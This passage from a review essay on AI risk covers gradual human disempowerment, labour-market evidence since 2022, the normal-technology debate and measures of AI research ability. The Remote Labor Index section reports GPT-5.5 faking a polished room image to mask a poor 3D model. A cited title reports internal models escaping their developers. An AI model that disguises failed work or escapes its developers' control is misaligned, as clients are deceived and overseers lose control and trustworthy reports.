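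The difficult part is showing that the collapse would be permanent. Countries have fallen apart and recovered, often with outside help, so for the collapse to last, the damage would have to weaken most of the world at once. Unlike Kasirzadeh's scenario, the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't require a collapse. The economy could keep growing while people lost influence, which would make the loss harder to notice.

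### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both accounts leave out conflict and include plenty of feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the process down. People react to what they believe a technology will do to them, often before it does anything, as when a rumour of bankruptcy starts a run on a sound bank. He expects the prospect of very powerful AI to be enough to provoke political movements and upheaval, which he calls a social singularity.

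Jedlička is right that a society is unlikely to become irrelevant without a fight. English kings lost most of their power only after Parliament's side had beheaded one in 1649 and driven out another in 1688. But resistance can fail, and Jedlička's argument gives little reason to expect it to succeed.

Welfare states are another reason for hope. They support children, pensioners and people too disabled to work, some of whom can neither earn money for the state nor threaten it, which suggests that governments don't help people only out of self-interest. But most of the voters who support these policies have worked and paid taxes, or expect to, and many expect to need help one day. Welfare states therefore show that people with power often look after people without it, but they are much less evidence of what would happen in a society where hardly anyone had power.

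Ownership might protect people too. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that if nobody earns wages and AI systems own nothing, all income goes to the human owners of capital. Governments could tax that income, and AI advisers could help people invest it. But Kulveit and colleagues cite a comparison with England's landed aristocrats, who held a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Ownership also depends on a state willing to enforce it. Someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but under full automation they couldn't.

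The critique's main objection is that the process would probably stop before everyone lost power. If AI systems do what they are told, heads of government and of AI companies can ask them for honest warnings, and these leaders are few enough to reach an agreement. The more likely result is therefore that a small group of people holds nearly all the power. The critique's guess is that all humans losing power even though alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

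This seems right about the first stage, and it brings the argument close to the intelligence curse. It is less reassuring for everyone outside the small group.

The same critique argues that a gradual problem leaves time to understand it and respond, but how much time is unclear. David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Woodhouse in *The Slow Way* that he expected the process to take about five years. Legislatures can act within five years, but they would have to begin before most voters had felt much harm.

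### Whether aligned AI could represent people

Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates, which would argue for a person's interests and keep up with other AI systems. Their critic thinks it could be a serious mistake to keep many decisions from aligned AI, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. Delegating can also give people more control, as hiring a good lawyer does in a lawsuit.

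Kulveit asks whose interests a superintelligence would represent. The most capable systems come from powerful companies and governments, so they are likely to serve those institutions first. Before a superintelligence exists, weaker AI may already have reduced people's influence, leaving them less able to demand one that serves them.

A client can dismiss a lawyer, get a second opinion and understand in broad terms what is at stake. If people can do the same with an AI delegate, they need not lose any influence by using one. People have much weaker control when the delegate belongs to the company they are in dispute with, or when only other AI systems can judge its work.

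### When the loss would be permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki consider disempowerment permanent when people no longer have meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and have no realistic means of getting it back. A loss of influence, however large, is not existential if people can reverse it.

People who lose power today have several ways to regain it. Voters can remove a government, soldiers can refuse orders, workers can bring a country to a standstill, and engineers can run essential services by hand. Bad regimes in the past also depended on people, so those that failed to meet basic needs eventually fell. The loss of power would become permanent if automation removed all of these checks at once. Recovery would also be harder if machines wrote laws that only machines could understand, or if people no longer knew how to run anything.

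Rule by a small group with loyal AI systems is harder to classify. Humanity as a species would not have lost control, because some humans would still control the future. But if the rulers, and later their heirs or machines, could keep everyone else from ever regaining a say, the outcome would fit most people's idea of a permanent and drastic loss of potential.

*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* objects that Kulveit and colleagues' argument assumes today's institutions serve people well enough to correct their own mistakes. Many people already have little influence over the institutions that govern them. Kulveit and colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming present institutions are just, only that AI threatens whatever alignment those institutions have with people's interests. The objection still matters for remedies, because preserving present institutions would also preserve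 their failures.

### Work and dignity in *Magnifica Humanitas*

People could keep their votes and incomes and still come to believe that human life matters less. Whether it does is a moral question that economic statistics can't settle. Pope Leo XIV (2026) treats this belief as the central danger in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical (a formal letter of Catholic teaching) on AI. He calls the idea that people must earn or justify their worth "particularly insidious". He writes that those who accept it end up seeing a person as "a resource to be used and exploited", which is close to Heidegger's complaint.

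He distinguishes four senses of dignity. Moral dignity concerns how people act, social dignity concerns the conditions they live in and the respect they receive, and existential dignity concerns how they see their own worth. Everyone has the fourth, which he calls ontological dignity, simply because they exist and God loves them. Nothing can reduce it, not even failure, exclusion or a machine that does their job better.

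Leo XIV nevertheless calls work "a requirement of the human condition". The distinction between kinds of dignity makes the two positions compatible. Losing a job can't lower a person's ontological dignity, but it can damage their self-respect and the respect they receive from others. He values work because people develop their abilities through it, support their families and achieve together what they couldn't alone.

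For this reason, he opposes relying on payments alone, though he accepts financial help in emergencies and wants fairer taxes. He thinks a rich, automated society that employed only a few people would leave the rest in "forced inactivity" and impoverish them as human beings. He wants companies that introduce AI to take verifiable steps to protect jobs and retrain workers. Where work declines anyway, he wants societies to rethink how work is connected to citizenship, so that people without jobs can still take part. His moral concern parallels Kulveit's worry about states that no longer need their citizens.

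Leo XIV also doubts that alignment is enough, because whoever controls the AI could build their own moral views into it. He warns that people who see humanity as something to improve or surpass will find it easier to call some lives less useful.

He bases human worth on religion, so readers who don't share his faith need another basis for it. Many find one in the idea of human rights, which he also invokes. His claims about work are easier to question, because they are partly about what happens to people without work.

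### Judgement and the worth of thinking

Some critics who rejected the extinction warnings of 2023 still thought AI was an existential threat, but to what makes human life worth living. Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat*, an essay from the Applied Ethics Center at UMass Boston, argues that people become worse at making judgements when algorithms decide whom to hire, who gets a loan and what to watch. It also argues that recommendations leave less room for lucky discoveries, and that students who no longer write essays lose a way of learning to think.

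The essay dismissed catastrophic scenarios partly because AI at the time couldn't plan. AI agents now can, so that reason no longer holds. The argument about judgement has become more pressing, because people can now hand over far more of their thinking than they could in 2023. But the essay offers no measurements of the decline it predicts. Some lost skills also matter little. Few people mind that calculators have probably made them worse at long division.

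Science Focus' *AI becoming sentient is risky, but that's not the big threat* imagines aliens who offer humanity a choice between invasion and replacement by doubles who eat, talk and work but never have an original thought. The second option might be worse than the risk of extinction. The essay warns that people could turn themselves into something like these doubles, because companies keep telling them that thinking is a chore they should be glad to give up. People who no longer want to govern themselves are easy to rule without force.

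*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that people will compete with other people who use AI before they compete with independent AI agents. If the AI's values shape the work of the people who use it, and those people outperform people working alone, important work could drift away from human values while people still appeared to be doing it. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* describes a similar sequence from a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo, in which people delegate because they are slower than AI, lose their abilities through lack of use, and finally can't resist. The skills most worth keeping are therefore those that people need to supervise AI, such as deciding what they want and recognising bad advice.

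### Worth without usefulness

If people's worth never depended on their usefulness, AI can't take it away. A newborn produces nothing, yet hardly anyone thinks its life counts for less than an engineer's. On this view, it is a moral mistake to conclude that people are worthless because machines outperform them, however capable the machines become.

Freedom from work could then benefit people. Much paid work is dull, exhausting or dangerous, and Leo XIV himself welcomes machines that take over such tasks. His examples of what makes a civilisation good include reading to a child and keeping an elderly person company. People do both without being employed, and would have more time for them if they didn't have to work.

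Unemployment today is also a poor guide to life under full automation. People who lose their jobs lose income, and they lose status compared with neighbours who still work. Neither loss is inevitable in a society where nobody has to work and everyone has enough. Retired people already live without jobs, and few people think less of them for it.

Keynes's worry that most of the idle rich lived badly is a reason for caution. Being occupied is also different from being needed. People still enjoy chess although computers play it far better. But if a machine operates more safely than a surgeon whose purpose in life is to save patients, she can't keep her old role without putting them at risk. She would have to find another purpose, which would be very hard for some people even with plenty of money.

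Having worth doesn't guarantee that others will respect it. Enslaved people had the same worth as their owners, but for centuries the law did not protect them. Whether a life without work felt like freedom would depend on whether people could count on their income and vote out a government that tried to withdraw it.

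## Jobs and pay since 2022

Most adults depend on wages, and a general fall in the value of human work would eventually lower employment or pay. Economists have looked for early signs of this by comparing jobs before and after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the United States, where most of this research comes from, total employment has hardly suffered, but employers have hired far fewer young people in some occupations. Economists disagree about how much of that drop in hiring AI caused.

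### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), which first appeared in August 2025 and has since been extended to June 2026. The researchers used records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time American workers each month. They ranked occupations by how far language models could take over the tasks involved, and divided the ranking into fifths.

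Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% after November 2022 in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in the exposed occupations in 2022, there were about 89 in 2026, 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if employment had grown as it did in the other occupations. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues report this gap of 19%, up from 15% a year earlier. The figure doesn't mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs.

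Employment of older workers, aged 35 to 49, grew by about 10% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI. Across all ages, employment rose by 6% in the whole sample and by 4% in the most exposed fifth.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, not because those already in them quit or lost their jobs more often than other young workers. It was widest in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them. The researchers measured this from records of requests to Anthropic's Claude models. In jobs where people mostly use AI to help them work, young people's employment did not fall in the same way. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces what textbooks teach more easily than what people learn on the job. If so, experienced workers are safer for now, but firms that stop hiring beginners will eventually run short of experienced people.

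### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher borrowing costs discourage hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) argue in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that higher rates affect employment in general but do not explain well a fall concentrated among beginners. Interest rates also matter most in occupations such as construction, which have little exposure to AI.

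The August revision tests several rival explanations. The table compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth.

| What the comparison allows for | Gap in employment growth, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of college graduates in the occupation | 9.1 |
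| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates make almost no difference. However, the measure of sensitivity to them predates 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rate rises affected office work.

Over-hiring by technology firms during the pandemic is another possible explanation, but it accounts for little of the gap, which is about the same without computer occupations and only slightly smaller without technology firms. Other exposed occupations also boomed in 2020. Among young workers, the most exposed fifth of occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss had reversed the boom by November 2022. The decline then continued for more than three years, which over-hiring doesn't explain.

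Education is a more serious alternative explanation. Controlling for it halves the gap, and controlling for all three factors leaves a gap that is no longer statistically significant. The payroll records aren't enough to distinguish between two possible reasons for this. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may replace the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case controlling for education also removes part of the effect of AI.

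The strongest criticism is that the gap may be much smaller in the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but 2.2 in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where the margin of error included zero. The researchers' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), attributes the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. The ADP sample also includes few very small firms. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues present their results as descriptive rather than causal.

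### Why national job figures look calm

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, studied the occupational mix, the share of workers in each occupation. If AI were replacing people on a large scale, the most exposed occupations should shrink relative to others. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes the Lab's results for the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release as showing stability. The mix was changing a little faster than in earlier periods, but the change had begun before AI was in wide use, according to beSpacific's summary of the report, *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025). Exposure to AI had no visible relation to changes in employment or unemployment.

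An update in early 2026 reached the same conclusion. It also found that unemployed people from jobs highly exposed to AI were not staying unemployed longer, according to a summary of Fortune's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it*. Some companies had announced large layoffs while promoting their use of AI, raising suspicions that they were blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

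A serious problem for a small group barely changes the Yale measure. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed fifths in 2022. An 11% fall in those jobs amounts to at most 0.10 × 0.57 × 0.11, or about 0.6% of all employment, so the Yale and ADP findings can both be right. The occupational mix also doesn't change if every accountant keeps a job at lower pay. The early-2026 update came before some of the most capable AI agents.

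Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) reports on a poll of 1,250 employed adults in which about 3% had lost a job to AI, 6% had moved into roles that AI created, and 9% had won promotions linked to it. The poll included only people with jobs, so it left out anyone who had lost a job and not found another.

Recent graduates are a better group to watch, because nearly all of them are looking for a first job. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the government's monthly household survey for June to August 2026. Unemployment among new graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who said they wanted a job but were not officially counted as unemployed added nearly two percentage points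 to the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports worse results for graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI. Their initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13%, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying sectors. Differences in measurement help reconcile the two papers. A programming graduate who ends up working in a shop counts as employed, so the unemployment rate misses the loss of pay. An average over all graduates also hides what happens to those from a few subjects.

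Some experienced workers may be losing jobs as well. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) follows claims for unemployment insurance, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite related work by Hyman as suggestive evidence of more layoffs among California graduates exposed to AI. Claims data capture layoffs well but miss many people who never found a job.

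### Pay and the price of skill

In the ADP records, base pay has changed much less than employment, and by similar amounts in occupations exposed and unexposed to AI. Those records exclude bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. Employers also rarely cut salaries quickly, so pay may change later than hiring.

Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo, found nearly the reverse in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, which compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. After 2023, occupations with heavy AI use had a 6.7% decline in real wage growth and no detectable loss of employment. They conclude that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay. But the decline was 24.3% for service workers and insignificant for top earners, an odd pattern for a technology best at office work. Low-paid workers' wages had risen unusually fast during the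 labour shortage after the pandemic, so some of the slowdown may be a return to normal.

Freelance markets should react sooner, because clients and workers agree a new price for each contract. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork through more than two million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand in the most exposed categories fell by about 7%. Education, job history and client ratings together became 7.8% less useful for predicting whom clients hired, while the freelancer's hourly rate became more useful. Clients therefore paid less attention to skill and more to price. This shift is closer than a drop in hiring to a loss in the value of human ability, but it is modest and concerns a single marketplace.

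Demand for freelancers has shifted as well as shrunk. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that projects related to AI had larger budgets and needed more hours. Both companies benefit if clients believe AI creates work for freelancers.

### The Remote Labor Index

Employment figures show what firms have done and may lag behind what AI can do. The Remote Labor Index measures AI's abilities more directly by giving AI agents jobs that clients could have paid a freelancer to do. The Center for AI Safety, which issued the 2023 extinction statement, built the index with the data company Scale AI.

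*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects from 23 categories of freelance work, including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Each project includes a written brief, any files the client supplied, and a professional's finished work. The professionals took 28.9 hours and charged $633 on average, although half of the projects cost $200 or less. Three people compare an AI's work on each project with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

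| AI system | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| *First scores, October 2025* | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% |
| Manus | 2.5% |
| *Later scores, 2026* | |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

Early agents often failed in crude ways, such as handing in corrupted files or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. They also succeeded mainly at low-paying projects. Manus passed 2.5% of all projects but would have earned only 1.2% of the total pay ($1,720 of $143,991).

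The later scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and part of the improvement may be due to a better test setup rather than better models. Agents now have up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI that criticises the work until it improves. The spending limit per project also rose from the $30 listed on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page to $50, or $150 for Fable 5. Clients could use similar tools, so the scores still show what people could get from AI in practice.

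At the full $150 each, 100 projects would cost $15,000 and produce about 16 acceptable results, at roughly $950 apiece. That is more than the average professional charged, even before paying someone to find the 84 failures. The cost would be lower if many projects stayed below the $150 limit, and clients could also reduce it by giving AI only the kinds of work it does well. But finding the failures takes some care. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 produced a poor 3D model and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the finished room. An AI judge that the Center for AI Safety tested accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human judges did.

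Long projects were no harder for AI than short ones. Agents could take minutes to finish some digital art or programming that would take a person hours, but they failed at things a skilled person does quickly, such as writing down music by ear.

The index leaves out work that involves physical labour, talking to clients or cooperating with a team. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that its tasks are so neatly defined that even a high score would not mean AI could replace a whole profession. That doubt still applies to newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on the research organisation Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

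### Why more code need not mean more software

AI agents are strongest at programming, so it should be one of the first fields where more capable AI leads to greater output. But writing code is only part of making software. Somebody also has to decide what to build, check the code, test it and make it work with the rest of the system, and these steps become bottlenecks once code can be written quickly.

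Counting changes to code can therefore make AI's effect look larger than it is, especially when managers have set a target for the number of changes. A developer can reach the target by splitting one change into two.

Demand for software also depends on users, who don't have more time or problems just because developers have more code. People still have to do the slow steps, at least until AI can review, test and choose projects well. But firms may need fewer programmers if customers don't want much more software.

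### Productivity and the labour share

National figures don't yet show machines replacing workers in large numbers. If AI were letting firms produce the same goods with far fewer people, output per hour should be rising very fast. But Carollo and colleagues found that AI's effect on productivity still appeared small around the middle of 2026.

Unemployment data showed no sign of a collapse either. In late September, the economist Guy Berger (2026) wrote in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* that the labour market's recovery had regained some momentum after pausing for a few months. He drew on official data such as unemployment insurance claims, as well as job postings and private surveys.

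The labour share is a poor guide to whether AI is replacing people, because in the wage models it can fall without anyone earning less.

The AI boom could lower labour's share of income without replacing workers. Companies that sell chips and computing power may make enormous profits while their customers keep all their staff. Data-centre chips also become obsolete quickly, and gross measures of national income include that depreciation, which can lower labour's measured share. Higher rents or weaker competition could lower the share without any AI, and it had been declining for decades before ChatGPT. To show that automation caused a fall, a study would have to find that the share fell most in the firms or industries that automated the most work with AI, and that it fell because they spent less on workers.

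### The economists' letter of July 2026

On 13 July 2026, economists with widely differing views warned in a joint statement that "AI may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" (Axios, *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*, 2026). They added that the result could be a larger transformation than the Industrial Revolution in far less time. They called for more research, and for policies and institutions to ensure that AI complements people and benefits society.

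Brynjolfsson organised the letter with Korinek, Ajay Agrawal and Tom Cunningham. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) counted more than 200 economists and AI researchers among the first signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates. The total later passed 2,500, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. Paul Krugman, the more conservative Tyler Cowen, and executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed.

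A month earlier, the Wall Street Journal had asked 16 leading economists how AI would affect the number of jobs. Half expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected gains, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The letter doesn't contradict them, because it describes what AI *could* do and gives no probability. Acemoglu signed it and called for redirecting AI to benefit workers, even though his own estimate of AI's effect on growth is very low, so economists could sign while doubting that a huge transformation is coming. Brynjolfsson had found no widespread job losses but still wanted governments to prepare for them. The letter is good evidence that many economists consider the possibility worth planning for, but it doesn't measure what AI has done so far.

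### Disruption or a general loss of value

People who lose work in an ordinary disruption can still find jobs in other occupations, whereas a general loss of labour's value would leave them unable to find similar pay anywhere. The growth in young people's employment in occupations less exposed to AI therefore matters as much as the fall in exposed ones. Together with the gains of experienced workers, that growth is strong evidence that a general loss had not begun by mid-2026.

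The later earnings of the graduates in the Census study would help show how serious the disruption is. If their earnings catch up after a few years in other sectors, the disruption will have been costly but familiar. It would be much more worrying if their earnings stayed low while the gap spread to older workers and then to occupations that AI hardly affects today.

The Remote Labor Index bears on whether people could keep moving to new kinds of work. Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI able to do all of today's remote work would probably be able to do new remote jobs as they appeared. Calculators could not do the other jobs open to the clerks they replaced. A rate of 15.8% is far from that point, but it has risen sixfold in less than a year, so it is unsafe to assume that it will stay low.

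Total employment, productivity and the labour share are much less useful for telling the two apart. In some models of full automation, wages keep rising until shortly before they collapse, so we would expect healthy figures today in either case. A sudden rise in unemployment would not be conclusive either, because an ordinary recession could cause one. It would be stronger evidence if employers still did not want the workers back after the economy recovered.

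## Whether present AI systems are too limited to be a threat

Total employment has held up since 2022 even though AI systems have become far more capable. Many people find this reassuring, because if the best systems can't yet run an office by themselves, they seem unlikely to overthrow humanity.

Some skeptics accept that AI is powerful and will become more so, but argue that ability in a laboratory gives a system no power over anyone. This is a better objection than the claim that AI merely repeats what it has read, which is now easy to reject. The skeptics point out that people have to build products around a system, connect it to other important systems and keep it supplied with chips and electricity, which takes years. They also argue that AI research faces delays of its own, so AI can't improve itself beyond human control in the meantime, and society can adapt as it did to electricity.

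### AI as normal technology

The fullest case for this view is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs, and they expect its largest effects to take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI's effects will be minor.

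Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages: researchers invent methods, such as language models; companies turn them into products; people and firms start using the products; and organisations, habits and laws change around them. A sudden advance in methods does little to speed up the later stages. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had barely affected productivity, because factories gained little from it until their owners redesigned them around the production line.

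Safety concerns also slow the development and adoption of AI. The American company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors' own diagnoses. Driverless cars took more than two decades to develop because practising on real roads can kill people. The program AlphaZero, which also learned through practice, mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself.

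The essay's most important idea for existential risk is the distinction between capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is how much it can change in the world. A system that could run a bank has no power over the bank until someone gives it access to the accounts. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, people who fear superintelligence assume that more capable systems will inevitably become more powerful, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think that institutions, incentives and rules come between capability and power.

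This is a useful correction to arguments that infer control directly from intelligence. It works less well for a system that is good at breaking into computers, because such a system can get access that nobody gave it.

### How Narayanan and Kapoor have refined their view

In September 2025 the two published a guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They stressed that they had never predicted AI progress would stall. Some readers had adopted their view after finding GPT-5, OpenAI's new model, disappointing. Narayanan and Kapoor told them that this was a bad reason to change their minds, and that a breakthrough the next day would be an equally bad one.

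They also explained that they had written little about recursive self-improvement because an AI that improves its own design still faces external limits, such as regulation and slow-moving organisations. They gave air traffic control as an example of how long such limits can last, since it still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. But they admitted in a footnote that their thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if recursive self-improvement was achieved. If it was wrong, they expected it to be wrong as a whole and not just in the details.

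On safety, they were more confident. They thought people could control AI without aligning it, and that this didn't "even seem particularly hard".

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's account of jobs but not their account of risk. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) replied in May that the two rest on different arguments. Slow adoption delays AI's effects on work, but it does not delay attackers, who can use a new capability immediately. Safety from misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. They therefore want governments to strengthen defences throughout society. Restrictions on a few companies would not work for long, they argue, because rivals can match the leading systems within months.

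That clarification makes slow adoption much less reassuring. If a human attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change, neither does an AI system acting without permission.

Gradual change isn't necessarily safe either. *AI is not normal technology* objects that gradual effects at first wouldn't show that AI resembles earlier technologies. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* asks whether the word "normal" can describe a future in which machines gradually become able to replace people in most activities. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario of gradual disempowerment doesn't require faster change than this.

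### Lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert is sceptical about the speed of AI progress for a different reason. In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in Interconnects, he writes that Good's idea of an intelligence explosion rests on three assumptions: AI can keep improving itself, each improvement leads to a larger one, and the process never loses efficiency. He agrees that AI has become central to building AI, but he expects the process to keep losing efficiency, so that progress will be closer to linear than explosive.

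He identifies three causes. The first is that AI agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's error on a test, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together and balance many measures at once. When he was a doctoral student, enthusiasts promised that automated methods would find better model designs, but these methods never changed his job.

The second is that adding more agents brings diminishing returns. Lambert uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a share *p* of the work can be divided among *n* workers and the rest can't, then

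speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *n*)

If 90% of a project can be divided among agents, ten thousand of them would finish it just under ten times as fast, because the other 10% takes as long as before. Copies of the same model also tend to have the same ideas. A researcher can direct three or four agents productively, and some can manage thirty, but Lambert doubts that many people could think of 300 useful tasks a day.

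The third is that people decide who gets computing power. Lambert thinks this slows progress only slightly, but he also thinks no company would leave billions of dollars' worth of computers entirely to an AI.

The second argument holds only if people keep doing the same share of the work. If AI learns to do half of the remaining 10%, the limit on the speed-up rises from tenfold to twentyfold, so the law can't show that self-improvement will stay slow. Lambert's conclusion is also less reassuring than his title, because he thinks AI could still replace most remote workers.

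### Unfamiliar problems and open mathematics

Some sceptics claim that AI fails when a problem is really new. The ARC Prize Foundation's test ARC-AGI-3 puts systems into unfamiliar environments that resemble small video games without instructions. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%, according to its paper *ARC-AGI-3*.

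By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The gap suggests that a low score can reflect the software around a model as well as the model itself. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives 79% on the standard setup for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

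Mathematics is stronger evidence, because nobody could have trained a system on the answers to unsolved problems. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI published ten results on long-standing open problems. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Astra, then unreleased, produced them. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the six months to early December, during a wave of AI results, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

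The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that on 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This problem, a relative of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, appeared the same month. The fictional AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book solves that problem.

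AI also succeeds by methods other than searching for counterexamples. djbinder found that among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

The claim that AI can't reason about new problems has therefore failed, but Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about tests still stands. They argued that the easier a task is to score, the less it resembles professional work. Proofs that a computer can check are among the easiest tasks to score. Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, and the disappointing results fit the warning.

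Demonstrations outside formal tests can mislead too. In May, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had not released the code. They still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

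### Choosing experiments

Lambert's argument depends heavily on whether AI has the judgement to do research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests part of that judgement by measuring how well a model designs experiments and learns from the results. The model describes each experiment in words, and a separate AI agent, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports back. This prevents a model from scoring well just because it is a good programmer.

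The eight tasks include choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one powerful chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and gave them the same budget and coding agent. At least two experts tried each task, and the best human attempt became the standard for comparison.

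The main measure is how much computing an expert needs to reach a given score, divided by how much the model needs. Claude Opus 5.5's ratio was 2.3, so it would need about 17 hours to reach a score that took an expert 40. It also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts did. The ratio is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Opus 5.5 also refused one of the eight tasks.

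The trend is more striking than the score, but it depends on what one measures.

| Measure | Time to double | Growth in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency with computing, before December 2025 | 14 months | 1.8 times |
| Efficiency with computing, since December 2025 | 3 months | 16 times |
| Quality of the final result, over the whole period | 14.6 months | 1.8 times |

Models are therefore reaching good results much sooner, but the quality of their final results shows no such acceleration. The three-month figure is also uncertain. Its confidence interval is 1.7 to 5 months, which would mean growth of between 5 and 133 times in a year.

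Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing model of AI progress to see what would follow if it held for research at the leading companies. The model's estimate of the chance that better experimental judgement alone would set off runaway improvement rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They describe this as a naive substitution, and the trend is a weak basis for it because it draws on less than a year of AI models.

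Sceptics can no longer say that AI lacks the judgement to choose experiments, at least where success has a clear score, but Lambert expected AI to do well at that kind of narrow research. Every TasteVal task has one score and quick feedback, and the models didn't have to decide which problem was worth studying. The ability to make that decision is hard to test. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for safety research, and estimates that human researchers agree with its answers only 77% of the time.

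TasteVal also leaves Lambert's point about large numbers of agents untouched, since each model ran one experiment at a time on one chip.

### The record of forecasts

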